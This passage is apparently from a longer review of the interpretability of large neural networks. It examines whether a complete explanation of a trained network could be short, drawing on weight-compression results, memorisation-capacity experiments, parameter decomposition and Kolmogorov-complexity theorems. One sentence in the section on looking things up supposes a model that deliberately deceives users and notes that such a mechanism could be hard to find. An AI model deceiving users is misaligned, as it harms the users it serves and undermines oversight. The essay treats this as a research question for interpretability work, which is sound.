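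There is a limit to how much this can save. Suppose the explanation came with an appendix that taught all the necessary concepts to a reader who had none of them. Together, the two texts would be a complete description that did not rely on prior knowledge, so they could not be shorter than the shortest such description. This means that

length of the explanation ≥ length of the shortest complete description − length of the appendix.

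The appendix would have to contain only what the reader already knows. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and suggest that people may know megabytes about each. At three megabytes per category, that is 90 gigabytes. If a model contained 10 terabytes of incompressible information, a reader with all this knowledge would still need an explanation of at least 9.9 terabytes.

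So human concepts can't make the manual 100 times shorter unless the model's 10 terabytes are highly compressible even without them, or readers have far more relevant knowledge than this estimate suggests. Referring to the same concept many times doesn't change the result, since a manual can define a concept once and then use its name. But for a 10-gigabyte model, the inequality would allow a very short explanation if the reader already knew most of what the model had learned.

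### Looking things up

The third premise is that nobody can grasp a text of that length. Millions of people use English Wikipedia by looking up what they need, though hardly anyone would try to read all of it. The shorter of Greenblatt's two manuals would be only about three times as long as Wikipedia. Programmers work the same way on software with tens of millions of lines of code, most of which they have never read. If understanding a network means being able to work through any part of it with tools and enough time, a long manual may be enough.

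Greenblatt suggested that the manual might not have to be written out in full if its pages could be worked out on request. In the same discussion, someone replied that AI systems could do most of the work. Greenblatt called this plausible and probably necessary for ambitious interpretability, but maintained that the result would not be small in absolute terms.

Looking things up works only if a reader can understand one entry without reading most of the others. An encyclopedia article on Dallas makes sense by itself. If each entry relied on twenty others, and each of those on twenty more, a reader who followed the references five steps deep could have to read more than three million entries. Gauderis and colleagues warn that researchers who divide a network into the wrong parts may describe every part correctly and still not explain the whole. Engineers divide software into parts that people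 can work on separately, but training need not produce a network with such parts.

Some questions also concern the whole manual, such as whether a model would ever deliberately deceive a user. Looking up "deception" might miss the relevant mechanism, which could be described under another name or spread across many entries. A computer that reads a gigabyte per second could scan 10 terabytes in under three hours, but someone would first have to specify what to search for.

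Length is only one obstacle to understanding, and often not the main one. Someone could read the weights of the digit classifier in the table in two hours and understand the network no better afterwards. Lillicrap and Kording note that even networks for recognising handwritten digits are hard to compress into a form that people find readable. The explanation in words of the small network with neurons A and B is longer than the network's eight numbers, but much easier to understand.

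Shortening a description can even make it harder to follow. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives an example from logic. Every logical connective, such as "and", "or" and "not", can be defined using only A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B". This shortens the list of basic symbols, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B" needs five arrows.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people favour explanations with a few simple principles because they have to remember, demonstrate and teach them. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do any of these things, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to be accurate but too complex to communicate. This gives some support to the compression argument by giving a reason to expect that trained networks have no short, readable explanation, but it does not show how long a readable one would have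 to be.

### Knowing how an engine works

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq thinks it is too early to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its completeness, because nobody yet knows the basic principles by which large language models work. He compares himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla with no idea how it could move. A blueprint of every plate and cable would be long, but the scholar first needs a basic understanding of combustion engines. Bushnaq would like the equivalent for language models, a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training it.

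If such principles exist, they could be short even though the full manual is long. They would also make the manual more useful, just as a blueprint is more useful to someone who knows what an engine does.

One objection is that general principles may not exist. A language model could be a huge collection of specialised rules with no overall design, in which case a sketch of how it works would explain little. Even if such principles exist, researchers may be unable to find them without first explaining many individual parts in detail.

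Lillicrap and Kording discuss a similar hope in neuroscience, that the brain might have a compact description at some intermediate level, just as physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. They answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. A compact model might be useful for some purposes, but they argue that it could not perform tasks that depend on many details about the world. The same reasoning suggests that a short program might show how a language model can talk but would not contain what the model has learned about balloons.

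Bushnaq's description of the field still seems accurate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a largely qualitative science that relies more on human judgement of experiments than on compact mathematical principles. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues write that methods for understanding models' internal mechanisms have lagged behind the models' capabilities.

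### What follows if the premises are true

If all three premises are true, and "grasp" means holding the whole explanation in mind, then nobody can grasp a complete and exact explanation of a large trained network. This would rule out the most ambitious version of full reverse-engineering, in which a researcher ends up with a few pages of pseudocode that do everything the model does.

People could still understand any particular part of the network, or a large group could understand all of it between them, as engineers do with an airliner. The argument also wouldn't rule out a short account of the general principles, or a shorter explanation that is wrong in some cases. How much shorter depends on how many errors one accepts and which ones.

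The argument also applies only to large models. A complete manual for a network with 10 million weights, at two bytes each, would take about 220 hours to read, or less than six weeks of full-time work. If researchers cannot explain a network of that size, the obstacle is something other than the explanation's length.

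## How far trained networks can be compressed

The second premise of the compression argument is that the information in a large trained network takes up nearly as much space as its weights. Engineers have gathered a lot of evidence on this because smaller models are cheaper to store and run. Their methods preserve different things. Lossless compression shortens the weight file but lets a computer restore every bit. Quantisation and pruning change the weights but keep the model's behaviour roughly the same. Training a smaller model to do the larger one's job preserves only its performance.

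### Shortening the file without changing the model

Many large language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation:

weight = ±1.m × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

The sign takes up one bit, the exponent e eight bits, and the digits m after the point seven bits. Most weights in a trained model are of similar size, so a few exponents occur again and again. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the three most common exponents accounted for more than 67% of the weights. A compressor can give common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. The shortest possible average length of such codes is the entropy,

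H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of weights with a given exponent. If all 256 exponents were equally common, H would be 8 bits. In these models it was about 2.6.

The other bits offer almost no savings. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured an entropy of about 6.97 bits for the seven digits and nearly 1 bit for the sign. The total is about 10.6 bits per weight, or two thirds of the original size. Working compressors come close to this. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) reduced the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from 812 to 551 gigabytes without changing its outputs. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 11 to 12 bits of entropy per weight in models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, so the result hardly depends on model size.

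These calculations treat each weight separately, so they would not detect a pattern across many weights. When Bravo and colleagues treated four neighbouring exponents as a unit, the entropy fell by at most another 0.43 bits per exponent. More complex patterns could still exist. For example, the binary digits of pi would look incompressible on such a test, though a short program can print them.

### Rounding and removing weights

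Most of the remaining bits make little difference to what a model does. Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. A group of weights shares a step size s, and each weight w in the group becomes s × round(w/s). If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2, which the file stores as the whole number 2. Four bits per weight allow 16 values, and two bits allow four.

*The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) compares two methods on a Llama model with three billion weights. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 11, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

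| Average bits per weight | Perplexity with HPTQ | Perplexity with GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 11.01 | 11.01 |
| 4.125 | 11.27 | 11.96 |
| 3.125 | 12.51 | 15.20 |
| 2.125 | 22.58 | 357.69 |

Two bits per weight can be enough if the method rounds several weights together. It replaces each group of weights with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of typical combinations, and stores only that entry's number. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when weights were rounded one at a time to two bits after training, models scored about 29% on question-answering tests, roughly what guessing would achieve. With codebooks and a little retraining, they scored 63–68%, compared with 71–73% before compression. Results varied more on tasks that require a model to write out reasoning or code. With codebooks alone, one model kept 51% of its original score on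 these tasks, another 62%, and a third all of it.

*Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) proposes that models lose real information below roughly 3.5 to 4 bits per value. One piece of evidence is Apple's on-device language model, which matches its uncompressed version at an average of 3.7 bits per weight. But the threshold varies with the model and the method. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), simple rounding to four bits lowered accuracy by 14.3 points in a model with 0.6 billion weights and by 5.6 points in one with 1.7 billion, while rounding to six bits did not lower accuracy in either. *BTC-LLM* (2025) shrinks a model from 13.48 to 0.65 gigabytes by using 0.7 bits per weight. When the same approach reduced a small model from one bit per weight to half a bit, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

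Pruning sets the least important weights to zero so that the file can leave them out. The file must also record which weights remain, so the percentage saved is smaller than the percentage of weights removed. If half of a model's 16-bit weights remain, they take up 8 bits per original weight, and marking which ones they are takes another bit, for a total of 9. With 4-bit weights, the total is 3 bits instead of 4, so removing half of the weights saves only a quarter of the file.

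How far one can compress a model also depends on which changes one is willing to ignore. Nina, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, argues in a LessWrong post that compression means choosing a signal and discarding the rest as noise, and that people have a good idea of which signals they care about. A commenter doubts that people know this. Standard tests can miss changes that matter to users. Zhang and colleagues point out that people rated an 8-bit version of the largest Llama 3.1 model lower than the original, especially on coding, although 8-bit models usually do well on benchmarks. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantised small models still write rare words they can no longer define.

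### One model in bits

Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion weights. The table shows the length of several descriptions of a model this size. The reading times again assume that English text carries one bit per character and is read nonstop at 250 words a minute. The lossless figure comes from another model with the same architecture.

| Description | Bits per weight | Total bits | File size | Reading time |
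|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 | 128 billion | 16.1 GB | 163 years |
| Lossless compression | 11.2 | 90 billion | 11.2 GB | 114 years |
| Four-bit quantisation | 4 | 32 billion | 4.0 GB | 41 years |
| Two-bit quantisation | 2 | 16 billion | 2.0 GB | 20 years |

If an explanation has to be exact, the premise holds up fairly well, since known methods remove only about 30% of the file. If small errors are acceptable, a quarter of the file is enough, and perhaps an eighth. This weakens the premise but barely affects the conclusion, because the compressed file would still take 20 years of nonstop reading, which nobody can do.

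### How much a model can store

Researchers can also measure how much information a model stores by training it on data whose information content they know. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up biographies, with details such as birth date and university drawn from lists of known length. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter (a weight or a bias). At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Rounding the weights to eight bits didn't reduce the amount stored per parameter, but rounding them to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits.

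Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a compressor can use these probabilities to give likely tokens short codes. The better the model has memorised the strings, the shorter their codes become:

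bits stored = bits in the strings − bits in the codes.

As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off. Across models with up to about seven million parameters, the maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter. The largest of these models stored 25.1 million bits, about as much information as 36,000 strings contain. Using 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each weight stored nothing.

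Other set-ups give lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found up to 2.00 bits per parameter in adapters, small sets of weights that developers add to a finished model. These measurements are lower bounds on capacity, because the same networks might store more with better training.

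If a network has memorised random strings, any completely faithful explanation of it must be at least as long as the information it stores about them. Anyone who had the explanation could recompute the network's predictions and use them to shorten the strings. Since random strings can't really be shortened, the explanation must contain at least as many bits as the predictions save. If the network stores 3.51 bits per parameter, the explanation must be at least about 22% as long as a file of its 16-bit weights.

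This minimum does not apply to models trained on ordinary text, because they may have stored less than they can hold. Morris and colleagues found that such models memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then memorise less and learn more general patterns. If Llama-3.1-8B were at capacity, at 2 to 3.5 bits per parameter, it would hold 16 to 28 billion bits. An explanation that included all of this information would be about as long as the quantised files in the table.

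Measurements of stored facts can mislead too. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, repeated the biography experiment with models whose weights take only three values. In a model with 25 million parameters, perplexity was 58% higher than with 16-bit weights, but the measured storage was 91% lower. When they examined the collapsed models token by token, they found that the whole increase in error was on birth months, which the models had never learned to predict. Predictions of the other facts had hardly changed, so the drop in measured storage was not evidence of massive forgetting.

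### Facts and procedures

A model that can add doesn't need to store every sum. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, while the method children learn at school takes a few lines and works for numbers of any length. Networks sometimes switch from storing answers to using a general method during training. In grokking, a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the network's description length typically falls at this point.

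Facts are harder to compress. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of an institution's founding year. If the year is between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so identifying the right one takes about 9 bits of information, which reasoning can't supply.

This difference shows up when developers replace a model with a smaller one. Li reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. Hendrycks and Hiscott assume that developers would have found a much smaller model if one were possible, and here they did, but it took three years. A tenfold reduction is still far short of the factor of billions that a one-paragraph explanation would imply. The smaller model is also not a description of the larger one, because models with equal scores can behave differently.

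Li then checked whether newer models also store more facts for their size, using 1,400 questions about facts that range from well known to very obscure. Across 100 models with known release dates, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month after allowing for size, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The trend on other benchmarks would have predicted a rise of 1.29 points a month. The number of parameters predicted the score well, but Li's selection of questions somewhat exaggerates this relationship because Li excluded any that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

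The facts may be the easier part to explain. Each one is simple to understand, so an explanation of a large model could be a huge reference work plus a much shorter description of how the model uses it. No one knows how short that description could be. Much of what a language model learns may also be neither a plain fact nor a general procedure. For example, which of two near-synonyms sounds right in a sentence depends on many weak regularities with exceptions.

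Smaller models are not necessarily easier to understand. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks for recognising everyday images below about 100,000 parameters. They stressed that people still could not understand the compressed networks in any meaningful sense.

### The training recipe as a description

Rerunning a network's training can in principle recreate its weights exactly, so the training code, data and random seed together also count as a complete description of the network. For a language model, this description is normally far longer than the weights. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 2,000 per parameter.

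The training recipe for a program that learns by self-play can be much shorter than the program's weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such program, AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength. According to standard information theory, its network contains hardly any information beyond the recipe. Finzi and colleagues think this misses what AlphaZero has learned, because the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

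One proposed measure, epiplexity, starts from the shortest description of some data that an observer with limited computing power could use. The description has two parts, a model of the patterns in the data and a record of whatever the model cannot predict, and epiplexity is the length of the model. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes from one step to the next. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules, but a more limited one does better by learning about the shapes that emerge and how they move. Computation can therefore create information for the limited observer, even though the rules fully determine the result. People are limited observers too, so a short recipe for producing a network can leave them with nearly everything still to learn about it.

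Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless think that researchers currently understand a network through its recipe, meaning its architecture, learning rule and training goal. Researchers can teach these to others, vary them and apply them to new problems, whereas the finished weights are of little use for anything except the task the network already performs. Lillicrap and Kording think neuroscience should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

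The objection is that a description of a network can be short, completely faithful and easy to read without explaining how the network works. The recipe for a self-play Go program has all three qualities, yet Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody can say how such a network chooses one move over another.

### Short descriptions for each input

Parameter decomposition aims for a description that is short for each input, even if the description of the whole network is long. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Lee Sharkey, who worked on the method, explains in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that the network should also need as few parts as possible for any one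 input, and that each part should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part.

The small network with neurons A = relu(x + y) and B = relu(x + y − 1), and output A − 2B, splits naturally into one part for each neuron. On the input (0, 0) it needs neither part, on (1, 0) and (0, 1) it needs only A, and on (1, 1) it needs both. If the four inputs are equally common, the network needs an average of one part per input.

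For the input (1, 1), the network's output is 2 − 2 = 0, and it is still 0 if both neurons are removed. A test that only removed both together would wrongly classify both parts as unnecessary. The latest version of the method, VPD, prevents this by requiring the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unnecessary parts is wholly or partly removed. Removing A alone changes the output to −2, so the two parts fail this test. The rule also prevents a decomposition from using a separate part for every input, which would amount to a lookup table.

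In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the largest they report decomposing. An earlier version of the method had decomposed only a single layer of GPT-2 small. They split the four-layer model's 24 internal weight matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 9,972 active parts. On average, the model needs 205 of these parts, about 2%, to process a token. Many parts have a recognisable role, such as helping to predict emoticons.

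An account of every part in the decomposition would be about as long as the original weights, but a reader would have much less to study for any one token. Each part consists of two lists, one for what it reads and one for what it writes, which together contain 1,536 or 3,840 numbers depending on the matrix. All the active parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The 205 parts for one token contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million, or 1% to 3% of the original.

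The short descriptions are also only roughly faithful. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the parts it supposedly needed for each token, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. They also searched for the most damaging way to remove the other parts. The removals found by a brief search did moderate harm, but a longer search found combinations that changed the output drastically.

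Knowing which parts a model uses does not explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly some parts influence others, but they note that nobody could compute the model's output from these traces alone. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and a part with few numbers could still do something complicated. In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they still describe the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times as large as the model they decomposed.

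## Theorems on explanation length and error

Compression experiments can show that a network has a short description, but proving that it has no explanation below a certain length requires a theorem. Such theorems exist and make the compression argument exact, but they prove less about trained networks than they seem to.

### Too few short texts

The simplest limit comes from counting. Suppose a function takes 20 bits as input and outputs yes or no. It has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs takes N = 1,048,576 bits. Each possible table defines a different function, so there are 2ᴺ such functions.

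Since the rules for reading an explanation are fixed, each text can be completely faithful to only one function. Fewer than 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁹ texts are at most half as long as the table, so even if every one were an explanation, they would cover fewer than one function in 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁷.

Each text covers more functions if it may contain errors. A text that may be wrong on a fraction δ of the inputs covers every function whose table differs from its own in at most δN places. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the standard estimate that there are at most 2 to the power N × H(δ) such tables, where

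H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

Texts of length L can therefore cover most functions only if L + N × H(δ) is at least about N. When L is half of N, H(δ) must be at least ½, so δ must be at least 0.11. For almost every function, then, an explanation half as long as the table is wrong on at least 11% of the inputs, or about 115,000 of them. Fewer than one function in 2³²⁰⁰⁰ has an explanation of this length that is wrong on 10% of the inputs or less.

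The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. The last column is for a simple explanation that lists as many answers as fit and defaults to "no" for the rest.

| Length, as a share of the full table | Lowest error for almost every function | Error from listing and guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 75% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 25% | 21% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 45% |

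Some explanations come very close to the middle column. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that a relatively small collection of tables can include one within a given error of every possible table. An explanation can then be just the number of the nearest table in that collection, which would be as short and accurate as the theory allows but would teach the reader nothing.

Trained networks, however, compute atypical functions. A table with one yes-or-no answer for each possible twenty-word prompt would have about 10⁹⁴ bits, while a model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up about 10¹¹. The function the model computes is therefore one of the very rare ones that can be described in far fewer bits than the table. Counting shows that such functions are rare, but not whether a given one has a description even shorter than the model's weights.

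Counting weight files instead of functions does not show that a trained network has no description much shorter than its weight file. If every file of a given size computed a different function, most of those functions would have no such description. But many files compute the same function, and training does not produce files at random.

### A simpler function must be wrong somewhere

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of the function f that a network computes is the length of the shortest program that computes f. An explanation that gives a definite output for every input also defines a function, g. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), then f and g differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for g would also compute f and be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is a contradiction.

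This result holds for any network and any form of explanation, including a decision tree, a list of rules or a text with fixed rules for reading it. But it guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input. Suppose f answers "no" to every 100-bit input except one chosen at random. Specifying the exception takes about 100 bits, so f is about 100 bits more complex than the function that always answers "no". The simpler function is wrong on about one input in 10³⁰. If the outputs are numbers, even that one error may be only a difference in the last decimal place.

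A simpler explanation must also have a nonzero average error if every input has some chance of occurring, because even one wrong answer then adds to the average. If some inputs never occur, a simpler explanation can have an average error of zero. Suppose a function on 20-bit inputs returns "no" whenever the first bit is 0 and random answers when it is 1. Its shortest program needs about 524,000 bits to store the random answers. If inputs that start with 1 never occur, the explanation "always no" has an average error of zero.

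An explanation can be shorter than the shortest program for f and still match f on every input that occurs. This isn't a contradiction, because turning the explanation into a program for f requires adding corrections for the inputs that never occur. In the example, those corrections take up all the bits that the explanation saves.

Full reverse-engineering has to cover every possible input, including those nobody will ever enter, so the theorem about a single wrong answer applies to it. Someone who only wants to explain a model's behaviour in ordinary use has an easier task. They can ignore a language model's responses to strings of random tokens, even though those responses may add a great deal to K(f).

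### Small regions

An explanation that stays within a given error everywhere also does so in any smaller region, so a local explanation never has to be longer than a global one. It can be much shorter if the function is smooth. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the outputs for any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. One way to explain such a function is to divide the input space into small cells and record one output for each. To stay within 0.1 of the right output everywhere, 64 cells are enough when d is 2, but this method uses about a trillion when d is 10. The output at a single input is enough to explain the function to the same accuracy within a distance of 0.1 from that input.

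An explanation's length doesn't always have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even though the number of cells does. For example, the average of ten numbers is a smooth function, and "take the average" explains it completely. Some smooth functions do need exponentially long explanations, again because there are too few short texts to describe them all. A trained network with thousands of inputs isn't one of them, because its weight file is already far shorter than a list of cells would be.

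The advantage of local explanations also shrinks as the region grows. If the function has no simple rule, the explanation needs another number for each cell added to the region. A set of local explanations that covers every region is as long in total as the global explanation it replaces.

### A claim about regulation

If some capable models are more complex than any explanation a person could follow, every such explanation of them will contain errors. It may therefore seem that no law can both allow AI systems of unlimited capability and require explanations that people can follow and that have negligible error.

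The weak point is the word "negligible". The theorem guarantees an error on at least one input, possibly one that nobody ever enters. A law that required a short and perfectly exact explanation of every model would be impossible to satisfy for some models, but a law that allowed rare errors might not be. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output. It does not require exactness on every input. Showing that a realistic law is impossible to satisfy would require knowing how large the errors of short explanations are, which the theorem does not establish.

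### Explaining a model that predicts well

A more recent theorem brings in the model's performance. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that the following four conditions cannot all hold:

- The model works in a complex environment, meaning that the right answers have no short description, even given the questions.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
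- The explanation is completely faithful.

The theorems assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, since people can read and remember only so much. They do not define interpretability further. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. By comparison, a model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits.

The proof combines an explanation with a code:

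1. Take an input x, the right answer y, and a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. A computer can use the explanation to work out Q(y|x), the probability that the model gives to y, and likewise for every other possible answer.
2. Using these probabilities, the computer can build a code in which likely answers have short codewords. The codeword for y has about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits.
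3. Anyone who has x, the explanation and the codeword can recover y. The explanation and the codeword together are therefore a description of y.
4. This description cannot be shorter than the shortest one.

It follows that

length of the explanation + length of the codeword ≥ length of the shortest description of the answer.

The exact statement has small extra terms, including a constant for the decoding program and a term that marks where the explanation ends, which is about 40 bits for a million-bit explanation. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs. If the model performs well, the codewords are short, so when the answers are also complex, the explanation has to supply the remaining bits needed to describe them.

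For a single question, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, because one can always describe an answer by writing it out. For example, if a model has to give the founding year of an institution and 512 years are equally likely, the answer takes 9 bits. The explanation therefore needs at most about 9 bits.

The shortest description gets longer when we treat many questions as a single input. If someone picked the founding year of each of a million institutions at random from the 512 possible years, the shortest description of all the answers would almost certainly be about 9 million bits long.

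| Probability the model gives to each right year | Codewords for all the answers | Minimum length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/512 (pure guessing) | 9 million bits | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 million bits | 8 million bits |
| 0.99 | 14,500 bits | 8.99 million bits |

At one bit per character, 8 million bits of English would fill 4,000 pages. Any explanation that covers all inputs must be at least this long, up to an additive constant, because it includes the explanation for this input.

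The minimum length implied by Morris and colleagues' experiments with random strings is a real example of this inequality. It has a definite value only because random strings almost certainly have no description shorter than the strings themselves.

Suzuki and Wang argue that a long explanation cannot be made easy to follow by being very regular, because a very regular text always has a short equivalent, and the inequality rules out short explanations of every kind.

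### How much the inequality can require

Complex answers alone do not make a long explanation necessary. Here are three things that a model might have to predict.

| What the model predicts | Shortest description of the answer | Codeword under the best model | Minimum length of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million new coin tosses each time | 1 million bits | 1 million bits | 0 |
| The same million random bits each time | 1 million bits | Almost 0 | 1 million bits |
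| The first million binary digits of pi | A short program | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Nobody can predict coin tosses, so the best model gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, and one sentence explains it completely. But a model that must reproduce a fixed sequence of random bits has to store them. Suzuki and Wang use a case like this to show that the required explanation can be arbitrarily long. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) similarly observe in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source that sends only two different messages conveys at most one bit per message, although both messages can be arbitrarily complex.

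What the inequality can require has an upper limit, which comes from repeating the proof with a description of the environment in place of the explanation. This description is a text from which a computer can work out the true probability of every answer. Together with a codeword based on those probabilities, it too describes the answer. The average length of such codewords is about the entropy of the answers, so on average

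shortest description of the answer ≤ shortest description of the environment + entropy.

A version of this appears as a theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), which also gives the entropy as a lower limit. It assumes that a computer can calculate the probabilities. No model's codewords can be shorter on average than the entropy, because no model predicts better than the true probabilities do. The explanation that the inequality requires is therefore at most

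(shortest description of the environment + entropy) − entropy = shortest description of the environment,

apart from small terms. The requirement is greatest when the model is nearly optimal, and even then it does not exceed the shortest description of the environment. For the repeated random bits, that description is a million bits long, and the inequality requires all of it.

So the theorem matters only if the world that a model predicts has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example is a reason to think that it has none. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that no short program can do what a large language model does, because nobody could get a computer to generate good text before such models existed. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument about smaller models. The theorem is rigorous, but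 applying it to language models relies on the same kind of evidence as the informal argument.

The explanation of a good model can also be much shorter than the description of its environment. Suzuki and Wang prove this with an environment that follows a simple rule, except that one particular string of a million random bits is very slightly more likely than the rule implies. An exact description of the environment has to include that string. A model that leaves out the string predicts almost as well as the best possible model, and the simple rule fully explains that model. Only an exactly optimal model needs an explanation as long as the description of the environment.

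### The shortest program and the weight file

All these minimum lengths depend on the shortest programs, not on the number of weights. A network with billions of weights can still have a very short program, as the self-play Go programs show. Under Suzuki and Wang's definition, the training recipe for such a network counts as a completely faithful explanation, even though anyone using it would first have to repeat the whole training run, because the definition sets no limit on time.

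Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as a limitation that their result doesn't restrict how long a computer may take to use a description. With a time limit, the minimum length could be much greater, but their theorem does not show by how much.

The minimum lengths are also impossible to calculate. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that one can approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above but not from below. Compressed files give only upper limits, but applying the theorems requires a lower limit, such as "no program under 10 gigabytes computes this function".

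A classic argument by Gregory Chaitin shows that mathematicians cannot prove from their usual axioms, if those axioms are sound, that no program under 10 gigabytes computes a given network's function. Suppose they could prove this for some network. A program far smaller than 10 gigabytes could then search through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, and then run the network that the proof was about. This program would compute the network's function, so the proved statement would be false.

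Therefore, neither theorem gives a figure for any model trained on ordinary data. There may be good reasons to believe that a language model has no short program, but they must come from experience with such models.

### How fast the length falls as errors are allowed

Both theorems are about error-free explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful ones to future work. But most people would accept a small error rate in exchange for a much shorter explanation, so they would want to know the shortest possible length at each error rate.

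Vereshchagin and Vitányi study this relationship for individual objects, which include the table of a yes-or-no function. Allowing more errors never makes the shortest text longer, and it saves at most about N × H(δ) bits. They prove that the length can fall in almost any way within these limits. The following table shows three possibilities for functions on 20-bit inputs, with lengths as shares of the full table of answers.

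| Function | No errors | 2% errors | 5% errors | 11% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No", with random exceptions on 11% of inputs | 50% | 36% | 21% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Picked from a list of widely differing functions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Completely random | 100% | 86% | 71% | 50% | 28% |

The function with exceptions and the function from the list are equally complex, so exact explanations of them have to be equally long. But for the function with exceptions, the short explanation "always no" is right on 89% of inputs. Allowing errors on up to 11% of inputs barely shortens the explanation of the function from the list, because any explanation that accurate still has to identify which function on the list it is.

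Vereshchagin and Vitányi also describe a case in which allowing more errors shortens the description steeply at first and then hardly at all. An exact description is about 73% as long as the table, while one that is wrong on a sixth of the inputs is only 8% as long. Allowing errors on a third of the inputs shortens it hardly any further.

We need empirical evidence to tell which of these a large language model resembles. Quantisation shows that allowing small errors shortens an explanation at least somewhat. Where a model has stored many independent facts, the explanation should shrink steadily but slowly as more errors are allowed. For example, leaving out 1,000 of the million founding years shortens a 9-million-bit explanation by 9,000 bits. Other parts may follow a simple rule with a long list of exceptions, and a short explanation could then cover most cases.

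De Rooij and Vitányi estimate such curves for simpler objects in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, using ordinary compression programs in place of Kolmogorov complexity. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe a test on a picture of a cross with random noise added. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation with about 250 bits matched the original cross except for three pixels. Beyond that point the error fell much more slowly, because the extra bits mostly described the noise.

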